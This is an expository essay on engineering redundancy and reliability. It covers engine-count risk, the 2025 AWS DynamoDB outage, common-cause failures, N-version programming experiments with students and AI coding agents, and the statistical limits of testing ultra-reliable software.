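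Downer gives only these inputs, but the risks are easy to calculate. Each engine explodes with probability 0.01 and stops harmlessly with probability 0.09. With two engines, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. The chance that both stop harmlessly, leaving no power, is 0.09² = 0.0081. The total is 0.028, so the airline loses the aircraft on 2.8% of flights. The same calculation for other numbers of engines gives:

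| Engines | Explosion | All engines stop without exploding | Total risk of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | less than 0.01% | 3.9% |

A second engine makes the aircraft much safer, but each one after that adds more risk from explosions than it removes from loss of power. This result depends on the proportion of failures that are explosive. If that were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, four engines would be safer than two, with the aircraft lost on about 0.4% of flights instead of about 1.2%. To choose the right number of engines, a designer therefore has to know something about how they fail, although redundancy was meant to make such knowledge unnecessary. Downer reports that Boeing, using quite different probabilities, also concluded that its 777 was safer with two engines because fewer engines meant less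 risk of a catastrophic engine failure.

Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, find that adding a redundant component generally does lower the probability of failure, even though component failures are rarely independent. The redundant component also costs money that a design team could spend on a better first component.

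### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, set out four conditions for useful backups in *When Redundancy Actually Helps*:

- The added complexity must not cause more downtime than the backup prevents.
- The system must be able to run with some of its parts missing.
- It must reliably tell healthy parts from unhealthy ones.
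- It must be able to return to full redundancy afterwards.

An outage at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how hard these conditions can be to meet. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Customers' computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one program regularly wrote new plans for these addresses, and three copies of another, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies ran in three separate zones so that updates could continue if one failed.

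Each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but only once, before it started. That left room for a rare sequence of events:

1. One Enactor was unusually slow and was still working through an old plan.
2. A second Enactor quickly applied a much newer plan everywhere and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
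4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which removed every numerical address for DynamoDB in the region.

All three Enactors were still running, but the deletion had left the system in a state where none of them could apply a new plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the outage began. Knock-on failures in other services lasted until the afternoon.

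Redundancy was part of the cause, because one Enactor working alone could not have got into this conflict. Running only one would not necessarily have been better for AWS, since it would have been a single point of failure and updates would have stopped whenever it did. The three copies shared the same records without enough protection against one another, and adding more copies would not have fixed that.

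Later that night, new AWS servers came into use before their network settings had reached them, so they failed automatic health checks although nothing was wrong with them. The system repeatedly removed working equipment from service, which left some customers with too little capacity until engineers turned off the automatic removal.

AWS's customer support site failed in another way. It switched to a different region as planned, and its designers had made it bypass a certain account system if that system didn't respond. But the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users. Lamport and colleagues had in mind this more general kind of failure, in which a part can give wrong answers as well as stop responding.

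Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach them, although updates to and from the affected region were delayed. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage started a debate about redundancy on AWS, including whether customers should spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud. AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic between servers, can remove when health checks fail. This limit is a form of bounding that works whether or not the health checks are right.

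### Do backups make people careless?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards on nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear near misses supported Perrow's theory, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure in three ways. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Each guard might make less effort because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan called social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer might take greater risks, which he called overcompensation.

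Machines do not shirk or overcompensate because they have a backup, but the people who run them may. Before the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA knew that the O-rings, the seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, were a problem. Each primary O-ring had a backup behind it, and no failure had ever got past both. Downer suggests that overconfidence encouraged by the backup might explain the decision to launch.

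Matthew Bunn of Harvard, replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), accepted that guards affect one another's performance but called Sagan's argument a warning, not proof that extra guards do harm. The results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards are then about 84% effective as a force, five are about 56% effective and six are useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's effectiveness then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. If the reduction is 5%, effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards.

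Bunn considered the second version more plausible, because many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently do not find the guards useless. He also gave reasons why more guards could help. A larger force may stand and fight when a smaller one, expecting to be outgunned, might run away. It can also assign two people to every critical task, and one traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five. But Bunn added dangers that Sagan had not mentioned, such as tired guards on longer shifts and hasty background checks, and he cited evidence of both at American nuclear plants after 2001.

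Other replies were more dismissive. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that its pitfalls had been exaggerated. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, was closer to Sagan. In Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Carroll held that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe.

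*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. In an earlier version of the paper, which sets out the equations, infiltration by attackers made security fall as managers hired more guards. Shirking alone wasted effort but did not stop the force from eventually reaching the desired level of security. Overcompensation alone did not make security fall, but it led managers to take on risky projects until the site was vulnerable to infiltration. The remedy the simulation suggested was to expand the supervision of guards along with their number.

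Ghaffarzadegan's simulation can show that Sagan's mechanisms are possible, but not how strong they are, because Ghaffarzadegan had to choose the strength of each effect. In the model, for example, guards lose almost half their effectiveness when there are twice as many as necessary, and never lose much more than that. Bunn said in 2004 that there were no public data on the real effect, and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. Such data would probably understate shirking, because the guards know when a test is under way.

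## Why backups fail together, and whether building them differently helps

The calculations for fuel valves and voting computers assumed that parts fail independently, meaning that one part's failure does not change the probability that another fails. But backups often have the same design, sit close together or rely on the same power supply, so one cause can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, quote an engineering standard that defines it as the failure of two or more components within a short time because of a single shared cause.

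### A shared design and a shared location

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two computers that calculated its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software and ran at the same time, so the rocket could switch to the second if the first failed. Both stopped about 37 seconds into the first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, found that each computer had failed while converting a number into a format too small to hold it. The backup stopped first, and the active computer stopped 72 milliseconds later. The rocket's main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

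The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked because that rocket gained horizontal speed more slowly. The calculation that failed was useful only before lift-off. The programmers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, but protected only four to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They believed the other three could not get too large.

Neither computer had broken. The specification required a computer to shut down after any error of this kind, because the designers were thinking of random hardware failures, which a backup can cover. Lions notes that this switched off "two still healthy critical units". A third identical computer would have shut down too.

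The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. Each had its own fluid, and the designers physically separated them so that no single event would disable all three. On 19 July 1989, a large disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three systems. The pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two wing engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the accident and one more died of injuries a month later. Downer reports that the aviation community had considered a triple hydraulic failure impossible.

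The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the break to a crack that an inspector had missed the year before, when it was already almost half an inch long. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) also says McDonnell Douglas should have designed the aircraft to protect its hydraulics better against engine debris. The investigators saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind, and recommended research into backup controls with a different power source.

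The two accidents call for different remedies. Mounting Ariane's computers at opposite ends of the rocket would not have helped, because they would still have run the same program. Three hydraulic systems of different makes would have been just as vulnerable to flying metal if their pipes had followed the same routes.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to include common causes in a calculation is the beta-factor model. It splits a part's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) of them have a cause that disables the backup as well, and the rest affect that part alone. If each of two parts fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

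βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. Suppose p is 0.001 and β is 0.05. The first term is then 0.00005 and the second is 0.00095², or about 0.0000009, so the probability that both parts fail is about 5.1 in 100,000. If the parts were independent, it would be one in a million. A double failure is therefore about 51 times as likely when 5% of each part's failures come from shared causes.

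| β | Double failures per million, if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 101 |

Adding a third identical part hardly helps. With β at 0.05, the probability that every part fails only drops from 51 to 50 in a million, because in this model a common cause disables every copy. Halving p by making the parts more reliable cuts double failures only by about half, whereas it would cut them to a quarter if the parts failed independently.

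Engineers estimate β from operating records. The best-known collection covers American nuclear plants. Ma and Kvarfordt report that, for components installed in pairs, about 2% of failure events between 1997 and 2015 disabled both. That figure is a share of events, whereas β is a share of one component's failures. Out of 100 events, each component would fail alone in 49, and both would fail together in two. Each component would then have failed 51 times, which makes β about 2/51, or 0.04.

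Older records give higher figures. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reports that 4.7% of events from 1980 to 1995 disabled both components. Plants may have improved since then, but the estimates also depend on the method and the years chosen. One calculation for 1991 to 2005 gave 4.1%, and another for 1995 to 2005 gave 1.7%. Analysts also have to judge from written reports whether two failures had the same cause.

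The records suggest that the beta-factor model overestimates how often all the components in a larger group fail at once. For components installed in threes, about 0.5% of failure events disabled all three, a quarter of the share for pairs. Ma and colleagues count 80 common-cause events in groups of two between 1995 and 2005, of which 25 were clear, simultaneous failures of the whole group. Only one of the 44 events in groups of 16 was a failure of this kind. A third or fourth copy can therefore add more protection than the model implies, though far less than if failures were independent.

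An industry average may also give little information about a particular machine. Only five American plants have two or more turbine-driven pumps of the type that supplies emergency water to the steam generators. Ma and Kvarfordt found no common-cause failures of these pumps between 2006 and 2020, and at most one ordinary failure of each type, so their estimate for the pumps is almost the same as the industry average.

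### Different programs for the same task

If backups fail together because they are alike, a designer can try making them different, an approach called diversity. It matters most for software, because copies of a program contain the same faults. In 1977 the computer scientists Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other. A voter then takes the majority result, as with von Neumann's three machines.

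Some systems use two programs without a vote. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control its signals and turned the lights red if they disagreed, because a stopped train is in a safe state. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, shows that such a pair can be safer than a voting trio. Suppose each program has a 90% chance of containing no faults. The chance that at least two programs in a trio are faulty is 2.8%, compared with 1% for both programs in a pair. An aircraft can't stop in flight, but it may be able to switch off one function. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. The system disconnected if their results differed for too long, and the crew could still land safely.

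Supporters of N-version programming hoped that voting would make up for testing each program less. One suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. These hopes depended on programmers making different mistakes, or at least on their programs failing on different inputs.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested the assumption with the computer scientist John Knight. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would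 not filter out the same faults from every program.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs.

Given each program's failure rate, two or more should fail on the same input about 126 times in the million tests if they fail independently. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, so chance cannot explain the difference. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

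The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. The programs also had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. The angle is then 180 degrees at the middle point and zero at either end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first each occurred in programs from both universities.

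Avizienis and three former students disputed the findings. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought the programs were too small, the testing inadequate and the student programmers' methods too casual for the experiment to count as N-version programming. In the critics' own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams had worked under stricter rules, and only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

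Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA team had also counted identical faults without checking whether its programs failed on the same inputs, and two unrelated faults can still cause failures on the same input. UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed much of the design, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

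Knight and Leveson have the better case on independence, because the critics had not tested it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) describes a later, larger study that did, led by David Eckhardt of NASA and using 20 programs written by 60 programmers at four universities. Knight and Leveson report that it reached the same conclusion as their own, although one of the critics, John Kelly, was in the research group.

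The critics' other claim, that disciplined development reduces shared faults, has some support. Bishop compares four experiments and finds eight groups of similar faults among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, but only two among the 12 programs of a later flight-control project. The later project's developers followed stricter rules and tested far more thoroughly. The projects also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rules. Knight and Leveson themselves wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still be useful if nobody calculated its reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently.

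### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In 1985 Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained mathematically how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose someone picks a program at random from all those that programmers might write for the task, and let the difficulty d of an input be the probability that the program fails on it. The average of d over all inputs is then the probability that a typical program fails.

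Two separately written programs both fail on a particular input with probability d × d. To find how often this happens in use, one averages d² over all inputs. By the definition of variance,

average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The first term on the right is the result for independent failures. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

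Suppose 99% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and the other 1% are hard, with one program in ten failing on each. A typical program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million. But both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and 1% of inputs are hard, so both fail on one input in 10,000. This is a hundred times higher than independence predicts, and about what the beta-factor model gives with β = 0.1.

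Bishop describes one reason why some inputs are harder. Programs often combine several conditions with "or", as in "sound the alarm if A or B or C is true". A mistake about A then affects the result only when B and C are both false. Since all the programs receive the same input, their mistakes about A can affect their results only on the same inputs. If B and C are both false on one input in ten, two programs with otherwise independent mistakes about A will fail together ten times as often as you would expect from multiplying their separate failure rates. The launch program contains many such steps, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case.

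In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to programs developed by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard with one method may be easy with another. The probability that both programs fail is then the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two difficulties. The covariance measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and unlike a variance, it can be negative.

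In the example, suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs. If both methods have the same hard inputs, the programs fail together once in 10,000 times, as before. If the hard inputs overlap only by chance, the programs fail together once in a million times, and if the inputs do not overlap, the programs never fail together. Programs that use different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

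Bishop found real examples in a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a reactor protection system. In some pairs of faults, one program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so the two programs could never be wrong at once. Nobody had planned these pairs. Other pairs failed together far more often than independence would predict, mostly because of problems in the specification. The theory shows what a designer should aim for, but not which methods will have different hard inputs.

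### Programs written by AI coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost of a project, but AI coding agents have made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. It used Knight and Leveson's specification and 69 setups, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. Each setup produced one program, and 48 of the 69 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

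In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently. This ratio is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986 because one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for about 85 of the expected joint failures. Without that program, about 30 joint failures would have been expected, and at least 419 would still have occurred.

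Most of these joint failures came from one misunderstanding. Two of the 15 conditions involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, this circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program wrongly reports that they do not fit. The published averages imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents, so changing the language or supplier did not reliably prevent it. Programs written by one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, never failed.

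*Reliability via N-version programming*, a post on the blog Shape of Code, notes that the agents' programs failed less often than the students' had, but adds that later human programmers also did better than the students. It suggests that AI companies might concentrate on keeping their models' mistakes from coinciding.

### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. They counted how often at least two programs failed on the same input in each of the 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs. The same calculation is possible for the 1986 programs. The last column shows what the published failure rates would imply if failures were independent.

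| Average failures per million tests | One program | Three programs with a vote | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, students | 702 | 37 | about 1 |
| Ron and colleagues, coding agents | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

Voting made the students' programs about 19 times more reliable on average and the agents' programs about three times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made both sets hundreds of times more reliable.

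Even much of the threefold improvement came from two better programs outvoting the one bad program, which caused over half of all the single-program failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would fall from 387 to about 173, while the average for trios would still be above 120.

Ron and colleagues also emphasise that 11,844 trios, or 68%, never failed. But 10,296 of these contained at least two programs that had never failed on their own, so the third could not affect the outcome. The other 1,548 show a real benefit of diversity, because at least two of their programs had failed at some point, but never on the same input. They make up 22% of the 7,000 trios with at most one perfect program. Nearly all the rest of those 7,000 contained two or more of the 18 programs with the same 419 failures, so the majority was wrong all 419 times.

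A developer might therefore gain more by finding one of the 27 good programs than by combining three at random. A random program had a 56% chance of never failing, against 68% for a random trio. Building several programs can help a developer find a good one, because if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Bishop reports that in a repeat of the reactor project, comparing the programs revealed 31 of 33 known faults. Comparison cannot reveal a mistake that all the programs share, so a long run without disagreement cannot show that such mistakes are rare enough for an airliner.

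Results from other experiments vary widely. Bishop reports that voting made the programs of the later flight-control project 13 times more reliable on average, but those of the NASA study only four times more reliable. Knight and Leveson quote failure rates for the NASA study that imply a 30-fold improvement, so estimates can differ considerably even for the same experiment. Designers therefore can't safely assume a particular figure for a new system.

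Different programs also offer little protection against a mistake in the specification, because every team works from it. In a German experiment with three programs, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found at first, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Bishop therefore suggests diversity at a higher level where possible, with protections that do different things. Canada's CANDU reactors, for instance, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so either can stop the reactor on its own.

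Premise 2 therefore needs a figure for how often the backups fail together, and designers cannot get it by multiplying the backups' separate failure rates. They have to ask what the backups have in common, which is a smaller task than listing every way they can fail. An engineer could notice that all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems ran close to the tail engine without foreseeing a cracked disk. But people can overlook something that backups share, as they did before the ash cloud of 1982.

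## Testing and quality assurance: what a clean record can show

Designers who don't know what their backups have in common can still run the whole system and count how often it fails, whatever the cause. Premise 3, on testing and quality assurance, relies partly on such counts, but counts alone cannot confirm failure rates as low as those in aviation.

### Looking for faults and measuring a failure rate

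Engineers test a system either to find faults they can remove or to estimate how often it will fail. To find faults, they test unusual cases, such as a sensor that sends meaningless data or a pilot who reverses a command halfway through. A system may fail many of these tests and still be very reliable in ordinary use, so the results are a poor guide to its failure rate.

To estimate the failure rate, testers have to pick cases at random from the operational profile, which describes the situations that arise in use and how often each occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and that the test oracle, the procedure for judging whether each result is right, must be correct. Testers who meet these conditions can estimate the rate without knowing anything about the faults.

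The estimate holds only for that operational profile. Suppose a driverless car makes a dangerous mistake once in a million miles on ordinary roads and once in 10,000 miles in roadworks. If roadworks make up 0.01% of its driving, it makes about 1.01 such mistakes per million miles. If they make up 1%, the rate almost doubles, to 1.99, although the car and its software are the same. Ariane 5's computers failed because of a similar change in operating conditions, as they were running software that had worked on the slower Ariane 4.

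### The rule of three

Suppose testers run n tests, chosen at random from the operational profile, and see no failures. If the system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

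(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The 200 acceptance tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, could show only that a program failed on fewer than about 1.5% of inputs.

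The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without one, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 aircraft flying day and night, the test would take 342 years. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to run more than 50% longer.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the system run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The chance of another t hours is even, and the chance of another 10t hours is only 1 in 11. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more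 hours without failure must first see a billion, or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

### Butler and Finelli's estimates

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long such tests would take. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. The table gives the expected wait for a single failure.

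| Units on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion hours (about 1.1 million years) |
| 10 | 1 billion hours (about 114,000 years) |
| 100 | 100 million hours (about 11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 1 million hours (114 years) |

Even then, a test that ends at the first failure and wrongly rejects a good system only 5% of the time would have a more than 50% chance of accepting a system ten times worse than required. Waiting for three failures makes the result much more dependable, but takes 342 years with 10,000 units.

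Butler and Finelli also asked whether programmers could reach one failure in a billion hours sooner by removing bugs as they found them. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which program A1's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. The programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach the target, even if the program handled only one input a minute. The last bug would cause a failure about once in 22 billion inputs. Testing 1,000 times faster than real time, they would need 42 years to find it.

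For five other programs, the same calculation gave 19 to 66 years. At more typical input rates, the times reach tens or hundreds of thousands of years. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

Debugging improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault hardly matters, but a program with 1,000 of them would fail about once every five years. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

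Repairs can also introduce new faults, and programmers can be sure of a repair only after another long run without failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems, a repair eventually becomes as likely to worsen the program as to improve it.

Faster computers have since let engineers simulate very long tests, as Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper. They point out that the main doubt then shifts to the simulator and the test oracle. If the simulator leaves out volcanic ash, for example, even a billion simulated hours are little evidence that the system can handle it.

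### Why assuming independence does not help

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to show that a system is reliable. Suppose three programs each fail on one run in a million, a rate testers can measure, and a computer runs all three once a second and takes a majority vote. If the programs fail independently, two or more will fail on the same run about once in 100 million hours. Engineers can calculate this figure from the individual failure rates, without testing for anything like that long.

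Butler and Finelli show that having programs vote on the output doesn't shorten the testing needed. If programs A and B fail on the same input, the vote goes wrong, so the whole system fails at least as often as A and B fail together. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, A and B must fail together less often than that, and measuring this takes as long as testing the whole system. Without measuring it or assuming that A and B fail independently, the system's chance of failing in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

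A long test can also make dependent programs look independent. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran them for a century would have a better than 90% chance of never seeing a joint failure. If they concluded that the programs were independent, they would calculate a joint failure rate over 300 times too low.

When joint failures are common, experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove the assumption that programs fail independently, but no feasible experiment can establish independence for extremely reliable programs. Butler and Finelli do not rule out a mathematical model that predicts joint failures from things testers can measure, but checking that the model still works at very low failure rates would need even more testing.

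### Process standards

Since testing falls so far short, regulators also look at how people built the system. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, sets objectives for which developers must supply evidence. Their number depends on the harm the software could do. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, gives these figures:

| Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Checked by people independent of the developers |
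|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| Major | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | 26 | 5 |

The most critical software has only two more objectives than the next level, but 12 more independent checks.

Aircraft software has a good safety record. Rushby wrote in 2017 that nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, although flawed requirements had played a part in some. The Boeing 777 upset of 2005 involved a hidden software error, so his claim holds only if that error counts as a flaw in the requirements or the upset doesn't count as a serious incident. Rushby also admits that nobody has a good understanding of why the guidelines work or why committees chose these objectives.

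Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical about process standards in general. They wrote in 2011 that there was still little hard evidence that recommended practices improve the chances of success. Even a perfect record would not prove much. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, then for an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. And if "success" means at most one failure in a billion hours, nobody can tell which past projects succeeded until their products have been in use for a very long time.

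A good process is still valuable, because it gives engineers a reason to think that a system may contain no dangerous faults at all. A system without such faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs. Let c be the probability that the system has none, and q the probability that a faulty system fails on any one flight. The chance of n flights without a failure is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

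As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but c stays the same. If engineers are 90% sure that an aircraft's software has no dangerous faults, they can be at least 90% sure that it will complete 100 million flights without a dangerous failure. No feasible test could show this. But Rushby notes that if they approve ten types of aircraft with this confidence, they should expect one to have dangerous faults in its software, so they also need tests and service experience.

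Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two kinds of evidence. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. A new aircraft type may fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 failure-free hours of testing would be enough to begin service. A first year without failures then supports a prediction for a larger fleet in the second. They call this bootstrapping, and accept that it exposes early users to more risk.

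The method explains how regulators could reasonably approve an aircraft that nobody has tested for a billion hours. But it depends heavily on the initial 95%, which comes from expert judgement about the process. Engineers can't replace that judgement with more testing, because that would require the billion hours.

### Proof, fault injection and combinations

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those that no tester would try. Littlewood and Strigini see two weaknesses. Proofs may contain mistakes, and they apply to a description of the program and its surroundings rather than to the real thing. Computers can now check each step, which largely solves the first problem, but it is harder to guarantee that the description is accurate. A proof that the Mars Polar Lander's software met its requirements would not have saved the spacecraft, because the requirements left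 out the false signals from its legs. Rushby notes that researchers have found faults in formally verified systems, where proof had eliminated one class of fault but left others.

In fault injection, engineers cause a failure on purpose, for instance by cutting a cable or corrupting a value in memory, and see whether the rest of the system copes. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and a backup should then take over. Waiting for 3,000 such failures would take 300 million hours, but engineers can trigger them in a laboratory. If the backup takes over all 3,000 times, then by the rule of three its chance of failing to do so is below 1 in 1,000. The computer and its backup would then fail together less than once in 100 million hours.

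The calculation is sound only if the injected failures resemble real ones. Aircraft engine tests show how hard this is. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes how testers run an engine at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire and how fast. Birds also fly in flocks and can hit two engines at once, so one engine's success in the test does not show how likely an aircraft is to lose two.

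Testers can also look systematically for failures that need a combination of conditions. Suppose a car's brakes may behave differently on dry or wet roads, with light or heavy loads, and with the anti-skid system on or off. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of conditions:

| Road | Load | Anti-skid system |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Light | On |
| Dry | Heavy | Off |
| Wet | Light | Off |
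| Wet | Heavy | On |

The saving grows quickly. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, but 13 well-chosen tests cover every combination of any three settings.

This approach works if most failures need only a few conditions. Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and his colleagues examined failure reports for products such as medical devices, web browsers and servers. One or two conditions triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than about six. This is encouraging for premise 3, because testers can cover all small combinations of known conditions even when they cannot cover every combination. But failures that need many conditions are also less likely to occur and be reported, so the data may understate how many such faults exist.

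Testers must also know which conditions to combine. The Boeing 777 failure of 2005 required only three events, but testers using a table of settings that ignored the order of those events would have missed it. Testers choose combinations for coverage, not according to how often they occur, so a clean result gives no direct estimate of the failure rate.

### Long service and small changes

Airliners have extremely low failure rates in service. Downer attributes this to new airliners being very similar to old ones. Officially, the FAA judges a new design by testing its parts and calculating the effect of redundancy. In practice, Downer argues, it relies on the service history of earlier aircraft and checks that the changes will not make the new design less safe. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before introducing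 them to airliners.

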